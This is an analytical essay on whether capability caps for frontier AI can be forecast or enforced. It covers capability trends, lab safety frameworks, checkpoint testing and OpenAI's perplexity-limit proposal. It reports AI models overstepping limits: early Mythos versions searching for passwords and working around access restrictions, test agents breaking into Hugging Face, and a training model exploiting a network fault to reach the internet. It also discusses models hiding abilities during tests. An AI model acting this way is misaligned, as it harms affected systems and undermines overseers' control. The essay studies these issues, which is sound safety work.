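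Marcus could have put more weight on the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings. AISI calculates from METR's results that software horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 (measured at 80 percent reliability). At that rate, the interval spans about eleven months of progress. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was even wider, from 5 to 66 hours, and contains the entire interval for Mythos Preview.

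In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains why this happens. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but its hardest tasks take people only about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR (2026) notes that errors are somewhat smaller when it compares two models, because their results are correlated, but it still sees little sense in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

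So some or all of the apparent jump on METR's chart could be noise, though the chart doesn't rule out a real jump. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that METR tested an early version of the model. When AISI added that result to METR's trend, the doubling time only fell from 4.2 months to 4 months.

### Checking the Epoch Capabilities Index

The index combines many tests into one scale of general ability, so that researchers can compare models even after the older tests have become too easy. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ability to its expected score. In simplified form this is

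score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and k is the steepness of the curve. The fitting procedure estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the available scores.

Suppose k is 0.2. On a test with difficulty 150, a model with ability 155 should score 73 percent and one with ability 160 should score 88 percent. On a test with difficulty 120, both should score above 99.9 percent, so their scores don't show which is stronger. Estimates for the strongest model therefore depend on the few tests that are still hard for it.

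Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, so a line rising from that score at the same rate reaches about 159.4 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had released no official score for the model, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, but *How good is Mythos?* calculated a score of 160.35 in May from public results and Epoch AI's code. That is about one point above the line, or just under a month of progress. The post uses a fitted trend instead and estimates that the model is one month ahead, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The estimate rose to two months when the post replaced a flawed coding test with a better one and added a few other tests.

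Marcus's claim therefore holds up, although the measurement isn't very precise. The 90 percent interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to almost half a year of progress at the current rate. Being on trend is also only partly reassuring, because the trend itself has become steeper. Epoch AI found that growth on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024.

Anthropic got a different answer from its own version of the index, which includes internal tests and tracks only Anthropic's models. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and found that the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it split them. According to *How good is Mythos?*, the model is five to seven months ahead of the company's earlier trend on Anthropic's chart. Anthropic warns that the error bars are large because most of its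 tests are now too easy for the model.

Both results can be true, because part of the apparent acceleration on Anthropic's own chart was the company catching up with its rivals. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on Epoch AI's index in February, when the line through Gemini 3 Pro stood at about 157. Anthropic was slightly behind its best rivals at that point and then moved slightly ahead of them.

### Seven months ahead in exploit development

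In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied the same method to about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

*How good is Mythos?* had earlier combined several cyber tests and found the model only 0.75 months ahead of trend. I trust Epoch AI's estimate more. The earlier analysis used AISI and Microsoft results for the early checkpoint, which Epoch AI found to be close to GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received. It also gave heavy weight to CyberGym, a test on which Mythos Preview was exactly on trend. Epoch AI suspects the best models have already reached the practical limit of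 that test. Two harder exploit tests released later show much larger gaps between models.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General index, unofficial estimate | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| General index with changed tests | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 | not given |
| Several cyber tests, mostly early checkpoint | 0.75 | up to 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 | 3 to 13 |

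Even "cyber" is too broad a category here, because an attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it. Epoch AI thinks it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Organisations in its sample recorded 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but they were also searching much harder, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

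An average can hide a jump like this. Suppose a general index weights ten fields equally. A model that is seven months ahead of trend in one field and on trend in the other nine would be 0.7 months ahead on the index. Differences between fields can be much larger than in this example. METR found that models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, partly because models process images poorly.

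Suppose a regulator has prepared its cyber defences for models up to three months ahead of trend, but watches only the general index. The index puts a model one month ahead, so the regulator lets the developer continue. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, the model's ability to develop exploits is seven months ahead, four months more than the regulator prepared for. At AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the regulator would expect the model to complete cyber tasks 16 percent longer than the trend implies, when it could actually complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the trend implies. This conversion is rough because the two measures use different tests, but even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval would use up the whole three-month allowance.

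The regulator could instead cover the gap by setting the cap on the general index 7 points lower, the equivalent of six months of progress. This would forbid many models with no unusual hacking skills, and the next model might have a larger gap or a gap in biology. Measuring the dangerous skill directly seems much better, if suitable tests exist.

General improvements could probably produce such a large gain in one field because an exploit, like the 32-step attack, fails if any stage fails. Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that the model could both turn flaws into usable building blocks and combine these into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

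### What Anthropic could have predicted

These trends don't show how well Anthropic could have predicted Mythos Preview, because only a forecast written before training could show that. Anthropic attributes the bend in its index to specific advances by human researchers, which it won't describe publicly. Its staff may have known about these advances before the training run and allowed for them in a private forecast, which AISI and Epoch AI could not do.

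Anthropic does admit that it wasn't aware of the level of risk from early versions of the model when it first deployed them internally. Some of those versions took reckless actions, such as searching for passwords and working around restrictions on their access. Anthropic had misjudged how the model would behave in long sessions, which its tests didn't imitate well. This doesn't show whether the model's hacking scores also surprised Anthropic.

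Forecasting the Firefox result numerically from earlier models would have been hard. The scaling law that OpenAI fitted to GPT-4's coding problems needs pass rates from weaker models, and Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice. Anthropic could have tried to get more successes from earlier models by fine-tuning them or giving them hints, but it has reported no such attempt. It restricted Mythos Preview after measuring what the model could do, much as OpenAI later paused some work on its Astra model over cyber ability. A cap on training would have required knowing the model's abilities earlier.

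## Company safety rules that test during training and keep a margin

AI companies can test checkpoints during training and stop short of a capability cap. This is the main reply to the objection that such a cap requires forecasts nobody can make. Companies began writing this approach into their safety rules in 2023. Whether it works depends on how often a company tests and how much room it leaves for error.

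### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model belongs at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs that it can copy itself and operate without human help. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Anthropic described the rules as having an if-then structure: if a system shows certain dangerous abilities, the company won't deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

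Anthropic admitted that stopping in time is difficult, because thorough tests are slow and probably require fine-tuning the model first. It therefore designed its tests to warn early. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so the warning should come at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

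Suppose a model would become dangerous at 100 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm should go off at 16.7 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before that point and finds nothing. The next test comes at four times as much compute, 66.7 units, and triggers the alarm when the model is below the dangerous level by a factor of only 1.5 (6 divided by 4). If the alarm point falls at random between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the typical remaining margin is a factor of 3.

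Anthropic intended this buffer, a factor of 1.5, to let training continue safely while staff run the tests. It also relied on the same buffer in case testers had failed to draw out everything a deployed model could do. It expected that in most such cases the buffer would make it unnecessary to withdraw the model. Together, these two uses can exhaust the buffer.

| Stage | Effective compute | Room left below 100 |
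|---|---|---|
| Test finds no warning sign | just under 16.7 | 6 times |
| Next test raises the alarm | 66.7 | 1.5 times |
| Training continues for ten days during the tests | 80 | 1.25 times |
| Better prompts and tools add a factor of 1.3 | 104 | none |

The numbers in the last two rows are invented but not extreme. A run that takes 50 days to reach 66.7 units at a constant speed adds 20 percent in another ten days. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold saving in pretraining to reasoning methods, and an elicitation gain of that size would have used up the whole sixfold buffer.

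Anthropic allowed for some of these gains in its definition of ASL-3, which includes anything a model could do after further post-training that costs less than 1 percent of total training cost. That limit would have excluded reinforcement learning on the scale DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

The buffer also depends on accurate measurements. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through changes in ability, such as loss on a test set. Under the invented scaling law used earlier for an ability that appears at a loss of 0.90, an error of 0.01 in that loss equals a factor of about 1.65 in compute, which is more than the margin left in the worst case. If the alarm goes off at a quarter of the dangerous level instead of a sixth, the model may already have reached that level by the next test.

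Anthropic planned to lock down access to the weights immediately if a model passed the next safety level during training, and its executives would decide whether to delete them. If the model was only close to the next level, the company would stop training until the security measures were ready. If the tests turned out to be too cautious, it would write new ones and continue training.

Forecasts had only a minor part in these rules. Anthropic promised to produce an internal forecast before each training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next level, but only to inform executives and the board. It said the forecasts were "not hard commitments".

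### OpenAI's shorter interval and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval, with tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. A hundredfold increase in compute requires six or seven tests at twofold intervals, compared with three or four at fourfold intervals. OpenAI would test versions of the model that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for the kind of misuse being tested.

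OpenAI's framework graded risk in areas such as cybersecurity as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and allowed further development only if safeguards kept the remaining risk at High or below. It had no numerical buffer, so a model tested just below the Critical threshold could have up to twice that threshold's effective compute by the next test, unless the tests gave early warning.

OpenAI relied more on forecasts than Anthropic did. Its restrictions applied when a model reached a risk level or when OpenAI forecast that it would. The company planned to study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, because measures such as better security take time to put in place.

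In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective prompting technique. They update their scaling estimates and find that a model still in training will reach Critical cyber capability when its training finishes, within six months. OpenAI then stops training until it has the necessary safeguards. A capability cap requires this kind of forecast, and the scenario also shows how a discovery about elicitation can change the forecast for a run already under way.

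Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the three companies, reports that the framework uses alert thresholds and that internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches one. METR found that all three early policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. An alert threshold provides a margin only if the company sets it far enough below the dangerous level, so it has the same measurement problem as Anthropic's buffer.

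### How the rules changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has kept the same central commitment through several revisions. The 2024 and May 2025 versions both describe a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic said it revised the policy in 2024 in response to a year's experience, and that the way it governs risk should be proportional to the risk, open to revision and suitable for other companies to adopt.

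Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a comprehensive rewrite, according to update notes reproduced on the Longterm Wiki. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centred on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with external review. The safety levels that had organised the 2023 policy had moved to notes in an appendix, and another appendix covered commitments related to competitors.

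Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, objected that the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued more generally that Anthropic has far more influence on other companies' safety practices if it stays at the frontier. His evidence that Anthropic still makes sacrifices for safety concerns the release of models rather than their training. He pointed out that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June.

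The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas of capability, down from four. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now produces one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether its safeguards are strong enough. It added the second to give more detail on how it designs safeguards and checks that they work. An internal advisory group uses both reports to advise whether the model is safe to deploy. The reports are most useful once there is a model to assess, so they suit decisions about release better than decisions about whether to start training.

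OpenAI also changed its definition of Critical cyber capability. In 2023, one way for a model to qualify was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. By August 2026, it was enough to do this in many well-protected critical systems. The new definition is easier to meet, which makes the rule stricter. But a forecast made against the old definition would no longer show whether a model stayed below the limit.

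### The forecast that the EU code requires

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code commit to estimating when their models will first exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. In this respect, the code goes further than Anthropic's internal forecasts.

Suppose a company estimates that its models have a 10 percent chance of exceeding a capability tier by January, 50 percent by June and 90 percent by December. If it plans to finish the safeguards for that tier in June, it has a 50 percent chance of being late. Planning for January cuts that chance to 10 percent, but the company may have paid for the safeguards almost a year before it needed them. The estimate helps the company choose a date and works well alongside checkpoint testing, which shows how close a model is to the tier but leaves little time to build safeguards.

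A company may apply its EU procedures mainly to models it has already released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, describes risk assessments for models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers models used inside the company only in some cases, and then for the risk that they get around human oversight.

### Measurements, not forecasts, behind the Astra pauses

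OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is the clearest example of a company slowing development as its model approached a risk level. The slowdown followed a July incident, not involving Astra, in which agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

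On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the rest of the account.

| Step in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident |
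| 7 August: "cannot rule out" statement and pause of some Astra work | Test results and expert assessments |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The incident and early test evidence about Astra |
| 28 August: restart of that run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September: Critical designation | Further tests and expert assessments |

In the tests behind the designation, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and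 ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

None of the three posts mentions OpenAI forecasting Astra's hacking ability before training it, though OpenAI may have done so privately. The closest thing to a forecast was the hold on the large reinforcement-learning run, because that run was for future versions of Astra. But OpenAI was waiting for evidence that its safeguards worked and that its models behaved well, and it gave no estimate of how capable the run would make those future versions.

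In the 2023 scenario, OpenAI had six months' warning of a Critical model. With Astra, the public record begins with a few days of test results on a model that already existed. OpenAI applied a sensible margin by tightening its controls as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level, 25 days before it confirmed that Astra had reached it. But some work on Astra had already been done under security that OpenAI then judged inadequate. If a cap had prohibited training a model to the Critical level, OpenAI would probably have broken it before knowing it had.

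OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. The release is consistent with the company's rules, which let it develop and release a model at any level if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

At the end of September, OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI applies the idea to training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already done so, asking developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's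 guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage.

A safety case has to explain how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing, describes the procedure. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

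This gives reviewers a chance to object before the model gains new abilities, which tests alone can't do. But it also makes the rules depend on forecasting again. The model will be more capable at the end of a training run than at the start, so reviewers who approve a sandbox for the run have to assume some limit on how capable it will become. OpenAI recommends attacking its own sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier runs to find weaknesses, but a sandbox that withstands one checkpoint may fail against a later, more capable one.

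### Jumps between tests

Checkpoint testing works only if dangerous abilities grow slowly compared with the interval between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that Anthropic's interval, a fourfold increase in computation, may be too long. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase, and infers that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less. If an ability develops over a threefold increase, testing at fourfold intervals leaves a 21 percent chance that no test falls within that increase. Testing at twofold intervals guarantees that at least one does.

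Testing more often doesn't solve the problem with the buffer. If an ability goes from absent to full strength over a threefold increase in compute, a model trained with a sixth of the dangerous amount won't have it, so testing for it directly can't give a warning that early. Testers would have to look for easier skills that develop first, such as the separate steps of an attack, or use hints or fine-tuning to bring the ability out early. Anthropic suggested starting with simple tests and running harder ones only if a model does well, which helps if the simple tests measure the right skills.

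Short intervals make forecasting easier. Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts were off by 2 points on average for runs up to 6.7 times larger, a bigger increase than either company allowed between tests. A developer could use the same kind of forecast at each checkpoint to decide whether it is safe to continue to the next one. The method works only with models that already do better than chance, so it is most useful for abilities that have begun to appear but are still well below the cap.

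A company that tracked effective compute through pretraining loss wouldn't notice gains from reinforcement learning, so it would have to rely on its three-monthly tests to catch them. At the growth rate Epoch AI cited, developers could scale up reasoning training 5.6-fold between two tests. OpenAI's rule about major breakthroughs could help, but only if staff recognise a breakthrough when they make one and retest their existing models.

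### What testers fail to draw out

A checkpoint that passes its tests may still be dangerous if the testers couldn't draw out everything it can do. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could determine the true upper limit of a model's abilities. The problem is worse midway through training, because the model hasn't yet gone through later fine-tuning. Anthropic committed to doing some fine-tuning for these tests and considered doing all of it at higher safety levels, which would make each test slower and more expensive.

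Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can draw out as much of a model's ability as people on the internet will after release. He concludes that companies should set their thresholds on the assumption that others will get further. Suppose users eventually get as much out of a model as testers would expect from one with twice the effective compute. In the worst case under Anthropic's rule, a model that triggers the alarm at 66.7 units then performs like one at 133, a third above the dangerous level. With twofold intervals and the same buffer, it would trigger the alarm at 33.3 units and perform like one at 66.7, a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

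This calculation assumes that the model is trying to do well. Anthropic warned that a more advanced model with unintended goals might recognise a test and hide its abilities. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking the training run if this passes a set threshold. If a model deliberately does badly, a larger buffer offers little protection, because the model's score may not rise as its abilities approach the cap.

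### Keeping a model safely while testing it

Developers also have to be able to hold a model safely until they know the test results. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, so the evaluation itself caused harm. OpenAI later tested its models on the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, with decoy targets nearby. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This suggests training can improve a model's behaviour considerably, although the result comes from a simulation OpenAI designed after the incident.

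IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that another failure followed on 20 September, when a research model still in training used a fault in OpenAI's network configuration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can cut off research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computation needed to run it, and wrote that the new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research.

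A late test result is acceptable if the model can't do much harm in the meantime. But some abilities would let a model escape or attack other systems during the test. Developers have to have containment ready before a checkpoint with those abilities exists, so they need to forecast these abilities at least as far ahead as the next test.

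## OpenAI's 2026 proposal to cap perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki asks developers to agree on common limits that combine perplexity with other measurements. Developers could then restrict training without forecasting abilities, whereas a company that tests checkpoints still has to forecast dangerous abilities up to the next test. Developers can forecast perplexity before a run much more accurately than they can forecast most test scores. But nobody knows which abilities a model will have at a given perplexity, so it is very hard to say where to set the limits.

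### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki describes pretraining as compressing text, and later training stages as drawing out abilities the model already has. He believes surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and he measures progress in pretraining by log-perplexity, the loss on held-out text.

The held-out text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Exame (2026) warns against comparing the results directly with those of models tested on other text. Pachocki chose this sample because OpenAI relies on it most, but he concedes that it is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

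The table adds one figure from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, which puts an unreleased OpenAI model at 0.732.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
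| A model used on open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | None given |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities he can't name |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the groundbreaking results began once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks research on pretraining could change just as suddenly, perhaps as early as 2027, and he doubts work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. Mowshowitz accepts this account of the mathematics but doubts it shows that lower loss caused the jump, since OpenAI's models were also improving in other ways at the time.

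Loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would need roughly three to four years to reach the window between 0.70 and 0.68 at the old rate, but five or six months at the new one. This is a trend over time, so OpenAI can't use it to predict what its next run will produce. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computation, and in smaller part to AI automating the work.

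### A limit that developers could forecast

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before exceeding it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He doesn't say what the first limit should be. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, as Exame notes, and he doesn't propose it as the limit. He asks developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that window, and how to look for flaws in their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses such models.

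The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone for going further, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Even so, the proposal solves a real problem. A capability cap needs a margin for forecast error, and a wide margin can rule out harmless work. Lower loss means a stronger model, so the proposed cap is a minimum loss. Suppose developers agree on a minimum of 0.70, and one developer's loss forecasts have a standard error of 0.005. With a margin of two standard errors, it may start any run with a forecast loss of 0.71 or higher. At OpenAI's pace since February 2026, that margin of 0.01 equals about 23 days of progress. A developer that forecast a test score with a standard error of 15 points would need a margin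 of 30 points, which could rule out years of harmless work.

The error of 0.005 is invented, but a good developer might achieve it. Marin's advance forecast for its largest Delphi run came within 0.2 percent, which would be an error of 0.0014 at a loss of 0.70. Errors will probably be larger when a developer changes its recipe.

A loss limit would also restrict abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can test for hacking skill only because they already know that hacking is a danger. Pachocki adds that tests go out of date quickly, while loss has remained useful since GPT-2. Tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by GPT-4, and most current tests would have been far too hard for the older models.

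### Where the limit belongs

Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki also acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand that the abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at those losses. He writes of the next window, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

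A loss limit therefore moves the uncertainty from the forecast to the choice of limit. If the first ability developers can't safely handle is equally likely to appear at any loss between 0.75 and 0.60, a minimum loss of 0.70 has a one-in-three chance of allowing a model with that ability. To reduce the chance to 2.3 percent, developers would have to set the minimum at almost 0.75, and OpenAI's unreleased model is already below that. Better loss forecasts wouldn't change either figure, because the uncertainty is about what models can do at each loss.

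Developers could avoid part of this problem by setting the limit at the loss of an existing model that they have tested thoroughly, because they wouldn't need to know what lies beyond it. If Lourie and colleagues are right that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, a developer could also learn something from the test results about its other models at the limit. This limit would be strict, since it would stop all further progress in pretraining until developers reached the milestone. It would also be odd to apply to rivals, whose models learn from different data.

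Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure. Developers use different test text and training data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, especially in step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows how low the loss can go.

PYMNTS also cites Google DeepMind researchers who caution that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model that predicts text well may still predict a common mistake.

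The unknown floor matters most for choosing a series of limits. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as a power law in effective compute, with an exponent of 0.05. If the floor is 0.40, lowering the loss from 0.73 to 0.69 takes about 13 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.60, the same reduction takes about 1,600 times as much. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. With limits at 0.73, 0.69 and 0.65, the last step could therefore allow a far larger gain in ability than the one before it, even though both lower the loss by the same amount.

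### What a limit set in 2023 would have stopped

Suppose the leading developers had agreed on a loss limit in 2023, soon after GPT-4's release. They would have had good reason to set it close to GPT-4's loss of about 0.91, because GPT-4 was the strongest model anyone had tested.

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's plot as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A cap slightly beyond GPT-4's level might therefore have prohibited GPT-4.5 but very little else that OpenAI released before 2026.

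Anthropic replied to the proposal on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which compares loss with general ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the last three columns apply three possible limits.

| Model | Loss | Ability score | Minimum loss 0.91 | Minimum loss 0.90 | Minimum loss 0.87 |
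|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

A limit of 0.90 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A limit of 0.91 would have forbidden all four models, including GPT-4o, the weakest. Developers in 2023 might have settled this difference of 0.01 by rounding, yet it determines whether OpenAI could have used any of these base models for its reasoning work.

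The same thing happened at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

The relation between loss and ability also changed over time. From GPT-4o to o3, the ability score rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, the score rose by about 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in the Epoch index comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss. A regulator who estimated in 2025 how much ability a given fall in loss adds would have greatly overestimated the gain a year later.

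The 2023 limit would still have been of some use. If developers had still not reached the milestone by 2026, a limit of 0.90 would have forbidden all base models with a loss below 0.8, which Pachocki links to the big advances in hacking and mathematics. It would have allowed o1 and o3, whose extra ability depends partly on written reasoning that a monitor can read. Someone who worries mainly about what models can do without visible reasoning might consider that a reasonable outcome.

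This defence assumes that developers would have behaved the same way under the cap. A developer that couldn't improve its base model for three years would have put more money and effort into reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how capable a model with a loss of 0.90 could have become by 2026, because OpenAI was also free to improve its pretraining while it went from 127 to 149.

### Tokenizers and test text

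Part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 may come from how OpenAI measured loss. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change.

The effect could be large. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, and a model assigns the same probability to the code as a whole, the total loss stays the same but is averaged over fewer tokens. A loss of 0.91 per token would then become 0.96, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be an improvement of about 0.05 over GPT-4, not 0.006. The comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is safer, because all three came after the switch.

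Changing the tokenizer could also weaken a cap. A developer close to the minimum could switch to longer tokens, which would raise the reported loss per token without making the model weaker, and then continue training. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests that laboratories might have to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

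The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample is less of a problem when every model is tested on the same text, because an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them. A worse problem would be if the newer models had been trained on code that more closely resembles the sample, since their loss would then fall without a matching gain in general ability.

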